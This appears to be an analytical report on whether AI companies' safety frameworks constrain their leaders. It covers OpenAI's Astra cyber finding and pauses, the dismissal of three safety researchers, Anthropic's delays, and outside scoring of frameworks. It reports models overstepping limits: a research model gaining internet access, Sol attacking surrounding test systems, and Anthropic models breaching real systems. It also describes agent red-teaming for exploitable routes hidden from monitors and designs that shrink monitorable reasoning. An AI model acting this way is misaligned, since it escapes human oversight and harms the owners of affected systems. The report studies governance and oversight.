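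Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote, "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". This claim about resources covers the whole industry and gives no figure for Anthropic. Benton wanted safety frameworks that meet minimum standards, and independent checks on whether companies follow them. He was about to start work at METR, which does such checks, so he had a professional interest in the idea, but he may also have taken the job because he believed in it.

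The departing Anthropic employee who said most about the company's decisions, Shaya Zarkesh, did not work on safety. He joined in October 2024, led a team that built research infrastructure, and left in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he wrote that he was disturbed by how strong the case seemingly had to be before the company would risk "falling behind". He gave two examples of Anthropic abandoning safety policies because of competition. It dropped its pledge to pause alone, and it reversed a decision to stop offering "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it doesn't keep business customers' data.

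Zarkesh thinks good intentions are part of the problem. If Anthropic's staff believe they are more responsible than their competitors, they can see keeping Anthropic ahead as a safety measure and justify almost any compromise that keeps it there. He wrote that he hadn't seen the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

His account fits the view that a safety document is leadership's current policy. Leaders who sincerely believe that falling behind would be more dangerous can amend the RSP instead of defying it. Zarkesh also gave Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run, letting in outside evaluators, and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. This suggests that he was not writing only to damage the company.

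### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. They say they lost their jobs for pressing safety concerns. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

The dispute grew out of a worry that people would lose the ability to monitor AI models' reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a "chain of thought" that people can check for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies discussed designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni helped write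 a similar one inside OpenAI.

On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra used a technique of this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", and the company started looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them, according to a Wall Street Journal reconstruction in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

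The researchers say that they got no written explanation. The reasons in the table are the ones they say OpenAI gave them verbally.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied how to monitor models' reasoning; technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation | He dealt with an outside party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
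| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; worked on limits that several companies could adopt | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised the contact, and he removed sensitive details first |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

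On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source of The Information's story and said it had undermined their work. They argued that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was taking part in it, and that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives. They wrote that if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, everyone left at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed.

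They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts with clear rules for such contact, and keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors. Korbak separately wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him for his warnings about monitoring (The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests (Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

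OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement printed by Financial Express. They wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." They agreed that the industry needed to commit to keeping models monitorable, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

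#### Which account is more believable

OpenAI has a reasonable case on some points. Model designs are among its most valuable secrets, and it hadn't approved Signal for this work. No one can use deleted messages to clear themselves, even if the messages were harmless. The three had also criticised OpenAI openly while they worked there. In a post quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. According to their letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", so Wang's public advocacy was hardly unusual there.

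Vagueness weakens OpenAI's case. The company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It has not publicly identified any information that the researchers passed on. A spokeswoman said that the use of Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals and that Wang's access to the email account wasn't in itself the problem, which makes it harder to tell what the problem was. Employers often have good reasons to keep such matters private, including fairness to the people they dismiss. But Korbak, Balesni and Wang had already discussed their cases in public, and an employer with a weak case would also have kept quiet.

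An earlier case makes some observers more suspicious. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). He claimed that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI really objected to his taking security concerns to the board, which Zvi finds credible. Zvi also noticed that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the October 2026 dismissals believed the researchers, while OpenAI's current employees said nothing. The employees may have been afraid to speak, or they may have known more than they could share.

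Outsiders can't tell which side is right. Both may be partly right, if the breaches were real but OpenAI would have forgiven them in people who caused it less trouble. Balesni himself allowed for a more innocent explanation, a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on the answer. Korbak said that colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. If that is true, the dismissals weaken one of the few ways the SSC could learn that leadership had rejected a warning. OpenAI could repair some of this damage without reopening the three cases by publishing rules on what staff may tell auditors and through which channels.

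The researchers' worst fear was that OpenAI would use their dismissal to shut METR out, but it had not done so by late October. That month, OpenAI reported that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property. OpenAI then allowed a limited inquiry and gave Korbak a place on it. He had influence, but leadership decided how much METR could see.

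### Claims that leaders overruled advice

The clearest report of overruled advice comes from two OpenAI employees who have not publicly resigned. The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face breach, they warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated this account in a letter to Altman on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter had left out the warnings.

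Unlike most of the resignation statements, this account describes specific advice that leadership rejected because of a launch date. It would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew which executives replied, whether the SAG ever saw the warning, and whether the framework required the monitoring that the two employees wanted. Leadership broke its own rule if the framework required that monitoring, and otherwise rejected good advice that no document obliged it to take.

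Leaders sometimes delay a launch for safety. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain, a safety executive, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company's decision matched her standard in this case, but her statement doesn't show whether anyone above her had wanted to release the model.

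### How far to trust people who leave, and people who stay

The number of protest resignations tells us little about how often executives overrule safety advice. Staff who think leadership listens have no reason to quit and rarely write open letters saying so, which means critics are overrepresented in public accounts. Some criticism is also missing from those accounts, because before OpenAI dropped its exit terms, some people who left with complaints couldn't publish them.

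Salib argues that the 2024 departures are themselves strong evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its support for safety work, because leaving would not otherwise have made sense. For somebody who believes that AI could be catastrophic, he writes, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work, with the best systems to study and the best chance to raise the alarm.

This would be more convincing if the researchers had given up the work when they left. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued similar research. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, also went to Anthropic that summer, and Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI, later joined Mira Murati's new company. A researcher might make such a move because a competitor offers somewhat better conditions, even if the old employer isn't terrible. After moving, the researcher also benefits if customers and recruits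 think badly of OpenAI. Leike criticized OpenAI before he announced his new job, and nothing suggests that he invented the criticism, but it was useful to his next employer.

Staff who stay have interests too. Many hold shares, and both companies were preparing stock market listings in September 2026, with Anthropic's value possibly approaching $2 trillion, according to Nolan. They also depend on their managers for computing power, promotions and interesting projects. Criticism from someone in that position, such as Hubinger's, therefore deserves more weight than praise from the same person would. But it is weaker evidence about authority if it doesn't describe a decision, and Hubinger's post doesn't.

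A statement is most useful when the person making it had access to the decision and gives details that others can check. Leike's complaint about computing power does well on both counts. Coxon's warning is weak evidence about sign-off by either measure, however well informed he is about the pace of research. Zarkesh's examples are easy to check because Anthropic's policy changes are public, but he doesn't say he was present when the company made them.

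### Whether speaking out can bind leaders

Public criticism could also have negative consequences for leadership, which would count toward binding under the definition used here. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that it often does. He says companies are scared that their staff will conclude "that they're the bad guys", because it would then be harder to keep and hire the people they need.

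OpenAI abandoned its exit terms within about a week of the first press report, after using them for years and without a court order or new law. The threat of staff leaving was credible because every employee would one day have to sign the same papers, and few safety disputes affect the whole staff so personally. In November 2023 employees did threaten to leave together, but their aim was to bring the chief executive back.

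Employees can also only punish a decision that they know about. Researchers who can read the SAG's recommendation before a launch could object in time to change the outcome, and leadership would have to consider whether they might quit. If they hear about it months later, or can't tell what the company promised, their resignation letters will criticize the company's culture rather than a specific decision.

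## Decisions in which safety rules met launch dates and budgets

The best evidence on whether a safety document binds a company's leaders comes from recorded decisions where it conflicted with a launch date or a budget. Nearly all the known cases are from OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics most often cite two early cases at OpenAI, its 2023 pledge of computing power and its 2024 testing of the GPT-4o model. In most of the later cases, from 2026, a company held work back, but it is hard to tell whether a safety document was the reason.

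### The computing pledge to Superalignment

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, so later purchases would not raise the amount. OpenAI did not specify whether the team would get a fifth of that capacity each year or a fifth of one year's capacity spread over the four years, about a quarter as much.

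In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the team had never received close to the 20 percent of computing power it was promised, and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A few days earlier Jan Leike had made a similar complaint under his own name, saying his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI has published no figures that would confirm or refute the report.

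The two-by-two test applies to budgets as well as launches. OpenAI's plan required leadership to use scarce chips for safety research. If Fortune's sources are right, leadership preferred to use them for something else, so its preference conflicted with the plan, and leadership got its way. The visible consequences were bad press and the loss of some researchers.

This is the clearest case against the view that safety documents bind leaders, though much of the evidence is anonymous. The pledge also had no timetable, so leaders could refuse each request and still say they would make up the difference by July 2027. They could no longer say that once they disbanded the team after ten months.

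### The testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, five months after publishing its first Preparedness Framework. The framework required staff to score the model for dangerous capabilities but set no minimum time for the tests. It barred release if the model scored above "medium" with safeguards in place.

That July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests into about a week to meet a launch date leadership had already chosen. Employees told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The company replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said staff had completed the tests, but that this was not the best way to do it and the company was rethinking its approach.

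In results published in August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" because of its ability to persuade people. That was the highest score at which the framework allowed a release, so by the official results, the framework permitted the launch that leadership wanted. The only harm to OpenAI from the launch was the criticism.

But the official figures may be wrong. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that a further analysis after the launch had found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. If so, OpenAI would have had to delay the launch had it tested the model more carefully beforehand. Leadership wouldn't have had to overrule anyone to avoid that delay, because fixing the launch date limited the testing that the rule depended on.

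Similar complaints came up the next year. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He could be right, since automated tests are faster, but speed alone doesn't show whether the tests found less.

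### Astra and the rule to halt development

In August 2026 a written rule applied, or nearly applied, to a model that OpenAI's leaders had said they wanted to release. If a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, the second Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

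After several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying that it was tightening its security controls and pausing only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.

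OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release. An official called this voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company still intended to release the model eventually. This is unusually good evidence of what leadership wanted, because the company stated its intention during the delay.

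On 18 August OpenAI described a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did a significant number of other tasks involving Astra. Staff were moving safety and alignment work to more secure systems first so that it could restart before other work.

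The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The company started releasing the model two days later. It reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

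To support its decision, OpenAI published some results from its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to get around its limits on cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier model Sol. In other tests, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of these tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

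Despite these large improvements, Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the requests in the first set, and OpenAI relied on further layers of protection to catch those. The framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so someone had to judge that the safeguards together were enough. The published figures can't show whether a more cautious person would have agreed.

#### Whether OpenAI followed the rule

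On a lenient reading, OpenAI easily followed the rule. The framework's requirements apply once a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI didn't determine that the model had reached it until 1 September. By then OpenAI believed its safeguards were adequate, so the rule didn't require it to halt anything. The August pauses were therefore a precaution beyond what the framework required.

On a stricter reading, the rule applied from 7 August, because a rule meant to prevent dangerous development would achieve little if the company could keep training while it finished confirming the danger. OpenAI seems to have read it this way too, since it cited the framework when it paused some of the work. But some Astra training and evaluation was still going ahead under the new controls on 18 August, which isn't a halt to "further development" in the ordinary sense.

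OpenAI could reply that the halt lasts only until it has *specified* the necessary standards. On 7 August it listed its new controls, including isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. Eleven days later it said it had defined stronger requirements and started to put them in place. If these controls and requirements count as the necessary standards, the compulsory halt might have lasted a few days at most, or no time at all.

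It is doubtful that these count as Critical safeguards, because the framework gives no examples to compare them with. The September announcement came closest to setting a standard. It gave two sensible aims, to stop malicious users and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, but it didn't say how good a safeguard must be. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already warned that the safeguard sections gave no level of assurance and so the text "isn't much of a commitment". Vague wording is also at issue in a complaint that OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards the framework required.

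On balance, OpenAI served much of the rule's purpose by stopping the least protected work and strengthening its safeguards before release, but it probably did not follow the rule as written. The wording is loose enough that OpenAI can claim it complied, and nobody outside the company can show otherwise.

It is also unclear who made these decisions. OpenAI's three announcements in August and September use "we" throughout and don't mention the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SAG was supposed to advise on both the threshold and the safeguards, but readers can't tell from the announcements whether it asked for more time, such as another month of testing.

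#### Whether the rule changed what leadership did

Of the 2026 cases, Astra comes closest to testing whether a safety document binds a company's leaders. OpenAI's leaders wanted to release the model, and on the stricter reading, the framework required them to stop. But the Hugging Face breach had given them another reason to stop, and OpenAI cited both developments as reasons for the slowdown. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company also insisted that its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach.

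In September OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. It had also begun restricting some research immediately after the incident, before it had any finding about Astra. This pause, the most widely reported one, therefore looks more like a response to the breach than to the rule.

The finding of 7 August had narrower effects. OpenAI extended its new monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It also required its strictest security for Astra, which kept many tasks paused for longer. These measures followed directly from the framework's threshold, though leaders worried about another breach might have adopted them anyway. The framework at least gave staff a reason to test for this capability and a name for what they found.

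The effect on OpenAI's budget and schedule is hard to measure. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but that figure doesn't include Astra's delay. Fortune added that other research and customer products continued.

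Another drawback of the limited release, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out, was that it would block some businesses and agencies from using Astra to fix their own weaknesses. Leadership would presumably have preferred to sell them the full model. The framework may have made a difference here too, because without the limits it would have been harder to argue that the safeguards were sufficient.

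### The rewritten framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached the level at which the framework called for a halt. The timing looks bad. If leadership had rewritten the rule that month and then released Astra under the new version, it would have been a clear case of changing a rule to avoid following it.

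In this case, OpenAI's leadership did not amend the framework before the launch. OpenAI designated and released Astra under the April 2025 text, and it had apparently not published a replacement by the end of November 2026. It had a plausible reason for a rewrite, since models were reaching levels that the framework's writers had only imagined, and the text had no safeguards for them. OpenAI had also described the framework as a "living document" from the start of this version.

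OpenAI may not have needed a new text, because the old one already let leadership decide whether the safeguards were good enough. The more serious problem is how long the gap has lasted. Three months after OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the public rule for the next Critical model was still to halt until OpenAI had specified standards, and nobody outside the company could read those standards.

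In November, OpenAI said it now required safety cases and stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training. It also said it believed that training its most advanced models responsibly meant doing so without live internet access. Some of this is stricter than anything in the 2025 framework, but OpenAI described these practices in a blog post, so leadership can drop them without going through the framework's amendment process or recording the change. Moving them into the framework would be an easy way for OpenAI to show that it means to keep them.

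### Pauses and shelved releases

Besides Astra's delay, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several decisions in 2026 to hold back a model or stop training. The table lists the main ones with the reasons the companies gave.

| Decision | What stopped | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding |
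| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New security and alignment requirements |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | No end date announced by mid-November | The model fell short of safety standards |
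| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | General release | February to June | Executive judgement about cyber capabilities |
| Anthropic, next model | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Executive judgement that standards should be higher |

#### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company had already stopped internal access to one long-running model by July, after failures that its tests had missed. The much broader September pause began after a research model obtained limited internet access, an incident OpenAI says it contained. The company then had teams of its own AI agents search for other weaknesses, fixed the ones they found, and restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

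The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI set this test, ran it and decided that it had passed. The restart didn't depend on a separate outside review by METR and Redwood, which had found other weaknesses earlier in the year. When METR and Redwood reported those weaknesses in late October, they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs.

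Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause had hurt the company competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They gave it as an example of a choice the company had to make without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). The competitive harm may well have been large, but nothing suggests that a rule stopped leaders who wanted to keep training that week. They said they paused because of an incident. In the two-by-two test, this is a case in which leadership wanted to wait and would have done so whether or not the framework required it.

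#### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI planned to release it in October but shelved it in September because the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI listed it among the models it holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

Leadership wanted to ship the model when it set the October date, but it may not have wanted to after seeing the results. Releasing a model that acts beyond its instructions, weeks after two embarrassing incidents, would have been commercially risky as well as dangerous. Even a chief executive with no interest in safety documents might have cancelled the release.

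The framework may have required the delay. It calls for safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour when the model is very capable in cybersecurity, as a successor to Astra presumably is. But OpenAI referred to its "standards" without citing a clause, and it hasn't published the standard that the model failed to meet. If it published that standard, the model's result and the SAG's recommendation, outsiders could tell whether a rule had forced leadership to delay the launch. For now, the delay could have happened because the framework worked as intended or because executives didn't like what they saw.

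### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to a limited group of partners for defensive security work, because it had decided the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. In its published safety assessment, the company said its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had not required this decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and by doing so had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. The RSP permitted release, but leadership chose to wait. Anthropic itself ruled out the RSP as the reason, so we can classify this case more confidently than most.

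Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up a lot for safety, but no evidence that the RSP can make them do so. The policy did not restrict general release over the danger that most worried the company that spring, so a leader who judged the risk differently could have released the model without violating it.

Anthropic was less forthcoming about pauses that summer. When OpenAI announced one in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By then it had discovered that its models had breached real systems during tests. As with OpenAI's September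 pause, leaders had a reason to stop that came from incidents rather than a written rule.

#### The six-week delay to pretraining

In the autumn, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, though no incident had prompted the change. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

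Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and began moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. It introduced a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

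Unusually, leadership's preference was on record before the announcement. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly to give work on preventing risks time to catch up. He then slowed his own company's pace but cited neither of the RSP's two remaining duties to delay, so this case also belongs in the cell where leadership waits by its own choice.

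*Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether the delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Two rounds of new models came out during the autumn, so the delay didn't affect the products customers were buying. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, though the blog notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the news can't account for the whole rise.

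The same blog also supplies the best evidence that the delay was real. On 26 October, in the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining of a new model "for more than a month". It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. False statements in such a filing carry a legal risk that false statements in an essay don't, so Anthropic probably did move a date, although the filing doesn't show how firm the original date was.

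Years of working under the RSP, writing risk assessments and recruiting people who care about safety could plausibly have made Anthropic's leaders want to wait, and someone at the company might object that this analysis gives the policy too little credit for that. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a near-term disadvantage. But he adds that at other times it doesn't, and an influence on what leaders want gives no protection when they want something else.

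### Long delays without a rule behind them

The length of a delay doesn't depend much on whether a written rule was involved. The delay with the strongest link to a rule was OpenAI's delay of Astra, which the company released less than four weeks after its first finding about the model. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, though no rule required it to.

One explanation is that leaders who choose a delay can make it as long as they think the danger warrants, while leaders who face a rule have a reason to satisfy it quickly. Another is that OpenAI had working safeguards sooner. There are too few cases to choose between them, and the two companies differ in many other ways.

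The difference matters more for ending a delay than for starting one. Anthropic's leaders decide whether security is good enough to start pretraining in January, and they could extend the wait or cut it short without amending anything. OpenAI's leaders had to state publicly that Astra's safeguards met the framework's test before they released it. This was a light requirement, since they applied the test themselves, but it put a claim on record that later evidence could disprove. In September OpenAI said it would advocate for international approaches to determining "when and how development should slow or stop". Until such standards exist, the people who order a pause will usually also decide when it ends.

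## What outside studies found

Outside researchers can't attend the meetings where leaders decide to release or pause a model, so most have studied the documents that companies publish. As a result, they know much more about what leaders are allowed to do than about their actual decisions.

### What OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to do

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used a method called affordance analysis in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular person. A football makes a game possible, but only for people who find the ball, know how to play and have others to play with.

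The method sorts an object's influence on people by strength. An object can request or demand that someone act. If someone already wants to act, it can encourage, discourage, refuse or allow the action. People can get round all of these except a demand or a refusal. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry.

Coggins and colleagues examined what the April 2025 Preparedness Framework did for the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). They took clauses from the text and labeled each one.

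| Clause in the framework | How Coggins and colleagues labelled it |
|---|---|
| Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair | Requests that the chief executive alone determine who carries out risk evaluations |
| Leadership can approve or reject the SAG's recommendations | Allows the chief executive to reject safety advice, and requests accountability to the SSC |
| Leadership can decide without the SAG | Allows the chief executive to bypass evaluations, and refuses the SAG any way to block this |
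| The board may reverse a decision | Requests that the board step in when necessary |

"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices" found no requirements anywhere in the framework, which is OpenAI's main safety policy. The framework requests tests for a few dangers, and it allows the chief executive to release a model even after the company's Safety Advisory Group has recommended more safeguards.

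The finding about the chief executive is sound because it follows from the plain wording of Appendix B. The claim that the framework demands nothing is weaker. It rests partly on the argument that the framework is materially just a PDF file, but that would be equally true of the strictest policy a company could write, so the argument can't distinguish a strong framework from a weak one. The argument also fits badly with the label "refuses" for the SAG clause, because if a file can't demand anything of a chief executive, it shouldn't be able to refuse the SAG anything.

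One reasonable reply is that the chief executive's power comes from running the company, whereas the SAG has only the powers that the framework gives it. The framework can therefore limit the SAG much more easily than it can limit the chief executive. On this reading, the analysis shows that OpenAI's leaders gave up very little of their existing authority.

Some of the labels are debatable. For example, the framework says the board "may" reverse a decision, which another reader could label as allowing rather than requesting. One criticism was out of date. Citing a May 2024 announcement, Coggins and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Altman, the chief executive, helped lead the SSC, but he had left the committee a year earlier. They studied one document from one company and acknowledge that they did not systematically examine how it interacts with regulation or competition.

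### Scores for written governance

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, which they took from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

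The median company scored 18 percent overall. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and OpenAI scored 33 percent. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

The gap was widest for governance, which covers who decides, who challenges the decision and who checks it. The median score was 20 percent, but a company that copied the best provisions would have scored 75. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow these arrangements from banks and airlines, whereas good methods for measuring the risk of advanced AI may not exist yet. If so, the low governance scores result from leaders' choices, which they could change without any scientific advance.

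The table shows governance scores for seven of the twelve companies, in percent.

| Company | Governance overall | Rules for go/no-go decisions | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 38 | 75 | 25 | 10 or less |
| OpenAI | 35 | 75 | 0 | 90 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 75 | 25 | 10 or less |
| xAI | 16 | 10 | 0 | 10 or less |
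| Meta | 15 | 75 | 0 | 10 or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 50 or more | 0 | 10 or less |

Most companies did fairly well at describing how they reach a decision, but far fewer gave anyone outside management a way to contest it. Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. On escalation, which covers what happens when something goes wrong, the chipmaker NVIDIA scored 75 percent, partly for promising regular safety drills. Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored 50 percent, and Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft scored 10 percent or less.

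Two companies changed their frameworks during the study. In September 2025 Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three councils that could approve its response plans with "appropriate governance function". xAI promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it had changed this to say that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They point out that a company might simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, but outsiders cannot know whether it has.

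Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so its score of 49 percent doesn't describe the policy now in force. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall and second on governance. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this, and readers can check G42's scores against the published reasoning, but a rater has an obvious interest in the score of a framework it helped write.

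#### How an untested procedure earns a high score

OpenAI's 90 percent score for board oversight is based on text that lets the SSC review decisions and lets the board reverse them. The score does not measure how often the board has used that power.

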